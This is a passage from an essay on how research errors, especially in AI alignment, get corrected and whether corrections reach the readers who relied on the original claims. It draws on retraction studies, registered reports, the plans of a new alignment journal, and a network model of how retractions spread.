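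The critics have an interest in the case, because they used it to argue for a new conference track for refutations. Their reanalysis is stronger evidence that the paper overclaimed than that min-p is useless. Min-p had the higher average in all 12 of their comparisons, and five were significant before the correction. If min-p made no difference, 12 tests would produce 0.6 significant results on average. The correction is also strict, since it requires a p-value below .05/12, or about .004.

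Other evidence is worse for min-p. The critics focused on settings meant to produce diverse text, partly because the authors had told them to. In the low-diversity settings, ordinary sampling, which the paper had left out, beat min-p in four of six comparisons. The critics also used about 6,000 hours of computing time on a mathematics benchmark and found that min-p was generally no better once every sampler had the same amount of tuning.

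Nguyen and colleagues responded well in some ways. They answered questions publicly, restored the missing scores, ran a new human study and thanked Schaeffer and Kazdan for helping improve the paper. They still call min-p superior and say the new study supports this. The critics concluded that it doesn't, because min-p did better mainly in settings where all the samplers produced worse text.

Outsiders, not ICLR's reviewers, brought about these changes. They had more time than the reviewers, used data that the authors had posted, and raised their objections before the final version was due. The case is therefore more like Redwood's, in which readers used published figures to question a claim, than like one in which reviewers force authors to be honest.

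### After acceptance

In their position paper on refutations, Schaeffer and colleagues explain that conference reviewers rarely have enough time to prove that a paper has a deep flaw, because they get a few weeks and the work often takes much longer. NeurIPS submissions grew about tenfold in less than a decade, to over 27,000 in 2025, while the supply of qualified reviewers grew much more slowly.

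Reviewers disperse once a paper is accepted. Journal editors can retract a paper against its authors' wishes, but Schaeffer and colleagues say that nobody at the largest machine learning conferences can force a withdrawal. They add that voluntarily withdrawing a paper after acceptance goes against the field's culture, even when authors acknowledge a mistake.

One of their examples concerns alignment. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and a second model, trained to predict human preferences, picks the best. Researchers want to know how far this moves the system from its original behavior, which they measure with a quantity called KL divergence. An influential OpenAI paper from 2020 on training models to write summaries gave a formula for it:

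KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

The formula gives only an upper limit on the divergence. If a model always writes the same answer, picking the best of ten changes nothing, so the true divergence is 0, but the formula gives 1.4. Other researchers had meanwhile used the formula to study what happens when a system optimizes too hard for predicted approval. As far as Schaeffer and colleagues know, nobody has checked how the correct calculation would change the original results. It may not change them much, since the formula can be close to the true value when a model's answers vary widely, but peer review didn't require anyone to check.

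They also mention Doc2Vec, a method for representing documents as lists of numbers. The Doc2Vec paper has nearly 14,000 citations, and one of its two authors has said publicly that the other's results were not reproducible. Readers have to piece this together from comments scattered across the internet.

The proposed track would accept authors' criticisms of their own work and other people's, and would link each accepted critique to the original paper. There is a precedent for inviting self-criticism. In 2020, ICML and NeurIPS hosted Machine Learning Retrospectives, which invited authors to discuss their old papers and correct mistakes in them. A dedicated track might offer more prestige, and so raise G in the author's sum, but it couldn't force anyone to submit.

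A refutation can also be wrong. One team claimed that a defense against adversarial examples didn't work, then found errors in its own experiments and revised the claim. Schaeffer and colleagues cite this as a risk of their proposal and suggest inviting the original authors into the review. The critics in this case also corrected themselves publicly without a track to encourage them.

### Committing before the results are known

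One form of peer review, the registered report, does get negative results published. Reviewers judge the question and the method before the study takes place, and the journal commits to publishing the paper whatever the result, provided the authors follow their plan.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The data supported the paper's first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

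Simple arithmetic shows how implausible the 96% is. If a fraction π of the tested hypotheses are true, studies detect true effects with probability W, and false hypotheses test positive with probability α, the share of positive results should be

πW + (1 − π)α

With statistical power (W) at 0.8 and α at 0.05, the share of positive results can't exceed 80% even if every hypothesis is true. The registered reports' 44% would require only about half of the hypotheses to be true. Many ordinary studies have power below 0.8, which makes their 96% even harder to explain without unpublished failures or selective analysis.

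Researchers chose which format to use, so differences between the two groups of studies could account for part of the gap. Many of the registered reports repeated earlier studies, presumably often because somebody doubted the original results, so their hypotheses may have been less likely to be true. Researchers may also prefer registered reports for risky ideas, since the format protects them if the idea fails.

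Both groups of papers had reviewers, but registered reports add the journal's commitment to publish whatever the result. This removes the author's reason to hide a failure and the reviewer's opportunity to reject the paper because of one. An author could also use the format to retest one of their own old claims. Reviewers would agree in advance on what counts as a fair test, which would make it harder to blame a failure on the execution afterwards, as Redwood did with adversarial training.

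Karl and colleagues report that preregistration, in which researchers commit publicly to a plan in advance, hasn't caught on in machine learning despite a NeurIPS workshop devoted to it. They attribute this partly to the field's speed and to researchers' need to change their plans. The test of SAE probes against standard methods on 113 datasets would have suited a registered report. But the team thought of one of its best baselines only after seeing SAE probes do well, and a rigid plan might have kept the weaker comparison. Researchers can usually add unplanned analyses to a registered report if they label them as such, so the format would not have prevented the discovery.

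### What the Alignment Journal would add

The new Alignment Journal is trying to improve ordinary review. In a series of forum posts, its organizers say they want to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. In their sample schedule, a standard review of a 20-page paper earns $600 if the reviewer submits it a week early. An excellent review that arrives two weeks early and supplies the published summary earns $1,500.

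The published summary, called a reviewer abstract, is the part of the plan most likely to get weaknesses into print. When reviews are confidential, readers normally learn only that the paper was accepted. Under this plan, a reviewer writes a few paragraphs for readers, including caveats and how the paper relates to earlier work. The journal plans to name the reviewers of accepted papers by default, and they may sign the abstract.

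The organizers of ODYSSEY, a 2025 conference, paid reviewers $100 for each abstract they wrote. One paper proposed a class of neural networks as a test case for a conjecture about the limits of interpretability. Its reviewer called the mathematical result "a fairly straightforward extension of known results", though a useful one. Another reviewer warned that a paper's theorems relied on strong assumptions and that readers expecting novel mathematics might be disappointed. Few authors would write this about their own papers. The organizers had worried about conflict over the abstracts but saw very little.

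Authors who can't persuade the reviewers or editors to change an abstract can withdraw the paper, and the journal then publishes nothing. The preprint stays online without the criticism. The journal plans to announce each paper that passes its initial screening, so outsiders could work out that a paper entered review but was never published, though not why.

The plans cover corrections in much less detail. The journal's list of undecided policies includes appeals, conflicts of interest and awards, but not what happens when an author or reader finds an error in a published article. Since the article is supposed to be an unchanging version of record, the journal will need a procedure for handling errors. A reviewer abstract could make the problem worse, because it describes what one expert thought when the paper was accepted. If nobody updates it, readers may assume that the paper's weaknesses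 are all known.

Forum users asked about negative results early on, and one asked whether the journal would accept papers based on their experimental setup, to reduce publication bias. An organizer thought this was a low priority because the journal would focus on foundational and conceptual work, which he expected to be less biased in this way than experimental psychology. The user accepted this answer.

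Another reader suggested something like registered reports for expensive computational experiments, and mentioned complaints that safety researchers select the most alarming examples of AI misbehavior. An organizer agreed that selective reporting was a real problem, but said a journal could stop it only by requiring preregistration, and authors could then publish elsewhere. He also thought the requirement would be too cumbersome for exploratory research.

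This is a good argument against requiring registered reports, but a single journal could still offer them as an option without anyone else's cooperation. Some authors would want the guarantee of publication. People determined to report their results selectively wouldn't use the option, but it would help a student whose honest experiment might fail. It would be of limited use at a journal with few experimental papers. One organizer said during planning that the journal did not yet intend to support replications of empirical work, although its editors have since said they want negative results and refutations.

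### Comments, AI reviews and paid checks

Forum commenters can do some of a reviewer's work, as they did for Redwood's announcement, but nobody has to comment, and the author doesn't have to reply. A journal editor recruits reviewers for obscure papers as well as famous ones, and expects the author to respond to every reviewer.

Schaeffer and colleagues distrust criticism on blogs and social media because they think an argument's success there depends too much on its author's following. They also complain that a peer-reviewed paper has an unfair advantage over an informal critique, because its authors can dismiss the critic until people lose interest. This advantage is smaller in alignment research, because when the original claim is itself a forum post, neither side can appeal to reviewers.

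AI could give some scrutiny to work that no expert has time to read. The Alignment Journal's post on its plans for AI describes a trial at the AAAI-26 conference, which gave each of 22,977 submissions one AI-written review for under $1 per paper. Survey respondents rated these reviews above human ones on six of nine quality measures, including detecting technical errors. But 49.4% of reviewers said the AI had missed things humans would catch, and only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation. The journal wants to use AI to find mistakes that an editor can quickly verify, and may eventually return papers with such mistakes to their authors automatically. Authors could run the same kind of check on a forum post today. But an AI reviewer, like a human one, can't see an experiment that the authors left out.

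Another approach is to pay people to look for errors after publication. ERROR, a program that psychologists at the University of Bern started in 2024, works like software companies' bounties for security flaws. It pays a specialist up to 1,000 Swiss francs to check an influential published paper, plus a bonus that grows with the seriousness of any errors. The AI Futures Project did something similar on a small scale when it paid titotal $500.

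Such checks raise the exposure risk, q, without requiring a journal. Consider again the invented forum author whose work hardly anyone checks. That author's q is 0.05, and revision becomes worthwhile above 0.1. Suppose a funder pays for checks on randomly chosen posts, and each check finds a serious error half the time. If the funder checks 11% of posts, q rises to

1 − 0.95 × (1 − 0.11 × 0.5) ≈ 0.102

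This is just enough to make every such author better off revising, including the 89% whose posts nobody checks. Checking 110 of 1,000 posts at $1,000 each would cost $110,000, before any bonuses.

The calculation works only if authors can't opt out. ERROR asks for authors' consent, partly because its reviewers need the data and code, and authors who already suspect a serious error have the most reason to refuse. To prevent such refusals, a funder could require grantees to share data and code and agree to random checks. It could also pay a bonus to authors who report an error before the check begins.

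## Do corrections reach the people who relied on the original claim?

A funder's random checks could lead an author to publish a correction, but they wouldn't make anybody read it. The author can admit the error in one line at the bottom of an old post, and researchers who built on the claim may never reopen it.

Reach also changes the author's sum. Suppose only a share r of the affected readers see the correction. The others can't give the author credit for it, but they can't think less of the author either, so the credit shrinks to rG and the loss from the admission to rA. The time T stays the same. Even a note that hardly anyone notices may protect its author from exposure, because the author can point to it when a critic turns up. Revising is then worthwhile when

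rG + qE > T + rA

For the invented forum author, G and A are both 2, so they cancel whatever r is, and the author gains nothing from an hour spent publicizing the correction. The invented journal author has a G of 1 and an A of 3, and is better off if nobody notices the correction. Only authors who expect more credit than embarrassment have a selfish reason to publicize a correction. Readers may therefore be most likely to miss the corrections that are easiest to make.

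### Citations of retracted papers

Most of the evidence on whether corrections reach readers concerns formal retractions in other sciences, mainly biomedicine. Kühberger, Streit and Scherndl (2022), in *Self-correction in science*, compared more than 3,000 retracted papers with papers chosen at random from the same journals and years. They counted citations for up to five years before and after the retraction.

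| Average citations per year | Before retraction | After retraction |
|---|---|---|
| Retracted papers | 4.85 | 1.93 |
| Comparison papers | 3.88 | 4.73 |

In one study, retraction cut citations by about 60%, at a stage when similar papers were gaining them. Lu and colleagues had earlier estimated a drop of more than 80% after five years. In both studies, some scientists kept citing the retracted work, and few seem to have been criticizing it. Kühberger and colleagues report limited evidence that negative citations make up well below 10% of the total.

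Comparing total citations before and after a retraction can understate its effect, because a paper retracted within a year of publication has had little time to collect citations beforehand. In *Citations of microRNA Biomarker Articles That Were Retracted*, about 30% of the retracted articles with any citations had more after the retraction than before. *Continued use of retracted papers* describes a study that compared equal periods before and after retraction for 250 biomedical articles, and found that citations fell for 96% of them.

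Some retractions fail badly. The 1998 paper that linked a childhood vaccine to autism was cited 642 times in the 12 years before its full retraction and 867 times in the 12 years after.

One reason corrections can miss people who relied on the original claim is that researchers often copy a reference from another paper without going back to the original, where they would find the notice. This may be why *Characteristics of retracted articles in ophthalmology* reports no significant difference in later citations between articles with "retraction" in the title and those without. However, the median was one citation in both groups, so a difference would have been hard to detect.

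A revision on a forum, like a failed replication, comes with no official notice. Kühberger and colleagues say that failed replications seem to reduce citations much less than retractions do, if at all. An author's own admission may be more persuasive than a replication the author disputes, but most forum corrections probably couldn't reduce citations by 60%.

### How a retraction spreads in a model

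People can keep believing a retracted claim because nobody told them about the retraction. LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor (2021), in *The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks*, studied this with a model adapted from epidemiology.

Everyone in the model is in one of three states: they haven't heard the claim, they believe it, or they know it is false. At each step the computer picks a person at random and pairs them with one of their contacts. If one believes the claim and the other hasn't heard it, both then believe it. If one believes it and the other knows it is false, the believer always changes their mind. If one knows it is false and the other hasn't heard it, nothing happens, because people rarely bring up the retraction of a finding the listener doesn't know about.

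This gives the false claim a head start. Suppose that in a group of 100 people who can all meet each other, one believes the claim and another knows it is false. The believer has 98 people to persuade, while the other person has only the believer to correct. At the first step, the claim is therefore 98 times as likely to spread as the retraction.

In LaCroix and colleagues' model, the retraction eventually reaches every believer if people never stop sharing what they have learned. In a more realistic version, people share news for only a limited number of steps. Some believers then never meet anyone who is still sharing the retraction, so they stay wrong permanently, even though nobody in the model is stubborn or biased.

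The limit also means that, in the model, a later retraction can leave fewer people with the false belief than an earlier one. Suppose people share news for 200 steps before losing interest. Each step involves two of the 100 people, so a person has four conversations on average in that time. If only a tenth of the group believes the claim, someone who knows about the retraction will correct 0.4 people on average, and the news will probably stop spreading. If everyone else believes it, that person will correct about four people, who will each correct others. As a rough rule, the retraction spreads widely once more than a quarter of the group believes the claim.

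Wanting a correction to reach more people is a poor reason to delay it. Delay generally means that more people believe the claim, and for longer, and they may base research on it in the meantime. An author who notices an error can correct it immediately and repeat the correction once more people have heard the original claim.

LaCroix and colleagues also found that retractions work better when they come from the person who made the claim. The retraction then spreads through the network along the same paths as the false belief and can overtake it, whereas a stranger's refutation starts somewhere else and may take a long time to reach the people who believe the claim. If this is true of real researchers, public revision has an advantage over criticism, because the author's followers are the people most likely to have believed the claim.

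In another version of the model, the population consists of two groups with few links between them. When the claim started in one group and the retraction in the other, far more people in the first group kept the false belief. Redwood's case is somewhat similar, because Redwood presented its injury classifier both on a forum and at NeurIPS but expressed regret about the tone only on the forum. However, LaCroix and colleagues saw little effect when the groups were less separate, and in the example they show, about four people in five have no contact in the other group. Many alignment researchers read both forums and conference papers, so those audiences are probably much less separate.

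The model suits claims that people adopt without much thought and that later turn out to be plainly false. Many alignment revisions are less clear-cut. Redwood told readers to be less impressed by adversarial training but did not claim that it doesn't work. A qualification like that is harder to pass on accurately in conversation than "that paper was wrong".

### What the data confirmed

In the model, delay helps because it gives the claim time to become widely known. Real claims become widely known for other reasons too, such as a famous author, so the model implies that well-known findings should be easier to retract. Memon, West and O'Connor (2025), in *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?*, tested this with two kinds of data. (Shahan Ali Memon also led the study of retracted authors' careers.)

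The citation test matched each of 5,256 papers retracted between 1990 and 2015 with unretracted papers from the same journal, year and discipline that had exactly as many citations up to the retraction, then compared their citations over the next five years. The more citations a paper had before its retraction, the more it lost afterwards, and the differences between all four citation groups were statistically significant.

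That result is partly automatic, because a paper that would have had 100 further citations can lose more than one that would have had two. Memon, West and O'Connor therefore also looked at the proportion lost. Among papers cited before the retraction, the proportion again rose with fame, but less clearly. Papers with more than 30 citations differed significantly from those with 1 to 8 (p = 0.03), but those with 9 to 30 didn't differ significantly from either group.

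The other test used Altmetric, a service that counts mentions of research in the news, on blogs and on social media. Among 3,271 retracted papers, each additional 100 citations went with about 20 more mentions in the year around the retraction.

These results support the prediction, with some reservations. Citing a paper doesn't prove belief in it, and the data don't separate people who relied on a paper from those who cited it as an example of a retraction. In a revised version of their paper, Memon and colleagues changed "clear support" for the citation prediction to "support". The new wording fairly describes the mixed evidence on proportions, but only someone comparing the two versions would notice the change.

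They did not test whether delay helps or whether authors correct their own claims more effectively than outsiders do. The nearest evidence on delay, from Kühberger and colleagues, favors early correction. Papers retracted within two years of publication later received 70% fewer citations than their comparison papers, while papers retracted after that received 52% fewer. This doesn't directly test the model, because an early retraction mostly warns people who haven't yet read the paper, whereas in the model delay helps with people who already believe it.

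If the finding about fame carries over to alignment research, people who write obscure posts are under less pressure to correct them, and readers are less likely to pass on the corrections. Memon and colleagues recommend that journals, preprint servers and search engines do more to publicize retractions of less influential work, because news of those retractions is least likely to spread by itself.

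### Notes, versions and copies

A note at the top of a post doesn't reach people who read the post earlier, or who know the claim from a talk or someone else's summary. Ziegler's separate follow-up had a better chance of reaching them. It has a score of 143 and 12 comments on LessWrong, so people read it, but nobody knows how many of them had also read the announcement in May.

Corrections to preprints can also miss earlier readers. A link to a paper on arXiv normally opens the newest version, so someone who looks up Redwood's paper today learns that the attack tool made contractors 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast, but someone who saved the May version still has the tenfold estimate. Researchers usually cite a preprint without saying which version they read, so their readers can't tell which figure they relied on.

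A reader who finds one of the two kinds of correction may still miss the other. The forum follow-up isn't in the reference list of the revised paper by Ziegler and colleagues, so someone who reaches the paper through a citation has no obvious way to find the team's more critical account of the project.

A careful author can check a reference list for formal retractions using the Retraction Watch database. Forum corrections appear to have no equivalent database, and no index linking them to the papers that cite the original claim. In a model by LaCroix and colleagues, all those who believed a retracted claim would eventually hear of the retraction if everyone were linked to a single source that never stopped sharing it. Journals and academic search engines could be that source for published papers, although LaCroix and colleagues complain that a Google Scholar search often brings up a retracted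 paper without its retraction. In alignment research, someone would first have to compile a list of corrections.

### Corrections that find new readers

An informal correction can also reach more people than its author planned. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, released a 12-minute narration of Redwood's follow-up in its series of course readings. It also narrated the original announcement, and the text of BlueDot Impact's *High-Stakes Alignment via Adversarial Training [Redwood Research Report]* begins with Redwood's note that the tone was too positive. TYPE III AUDIO, which produces such recordings, lists the announcement among the readings for an alignment course, with the same note at the top. Redwood had put the note inside the post, so people who copied the post later copied the note too, though a recording from the summer of 2022 would not have included it.

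Scott Alexander brought Redwood's project to a much broader audience with his Astral Codex Ten post *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, a comic account of a language model trained on thousands of Alex Rider fan fiction stories. He reports that Redwood failed to build an unbeatable classifier and passes on the team's own explanations. He also quotes several passages that fooled the classifier, including one with exploding eyes.

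Many of the students and blog readers had presumably never heard Redwood's original claim. LaCroix and colleagues model such people as having no interest in a correction, but acknowledge that some retractions are interesting in their own right. An account of a failure can spread among people who never heard the original claim if it has a good story or a practical lesson. METR's one-line log entry about its regularization mistake had no story or lesson. Memon and colleagues similarly suggest that journals explain in a retraction how the original claim could mislead future research.

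Teaching a correction mainly protects future readers. A researcher who planned a project around the announcement in June 2022 is unlikely to take an introductory course afterwards, so even a large audience wouldn't show that the correction had reached the people who relied on the original claim.

### Judging frequency and reach together

A field can correct many errors and still inform few of the people they misled. The following numbers are invented:

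| | Errors corrected | Affected readers reached by each correction | Affected readers informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal field | 60% | 20% | 12% |
| Journal field | 20% | 50% | 10% |

The informal field corrects three times as many errors as the journals, but each correction reaches a smaller share of the affected readers, so it informs only slightly more of them overall. If its corrections each reached 15% of those readers instead of 20%, it would inform 9% overall and fall behind the journals. Comparing only the number of corrections, or only their reach, would therefore be misleading.

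Multiplying the two percentages assumes that every error misled equally many people. Suppose instead that the informal field has ten errors, one that misled 100 people and nine that misled 10 each. If the six corrected errors include the one that misled 100, corrections inform 30 of the 190 affected readers, or 16%. Otherwise they inform 12, or 6%. The result depends heavily on whether authors correct the most influential claims.

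Nobody appears to have measured how often corrections in alignment research reach the people who relied on the original claim. A researcher could start by asking everyone who cited a few corrected posts and preprints whether they knew about the corrections. Authors who correct their work could also write to the people who cited it. For a preprint with 40 citing papers, at five minutes a message, that would take a little over three hours.
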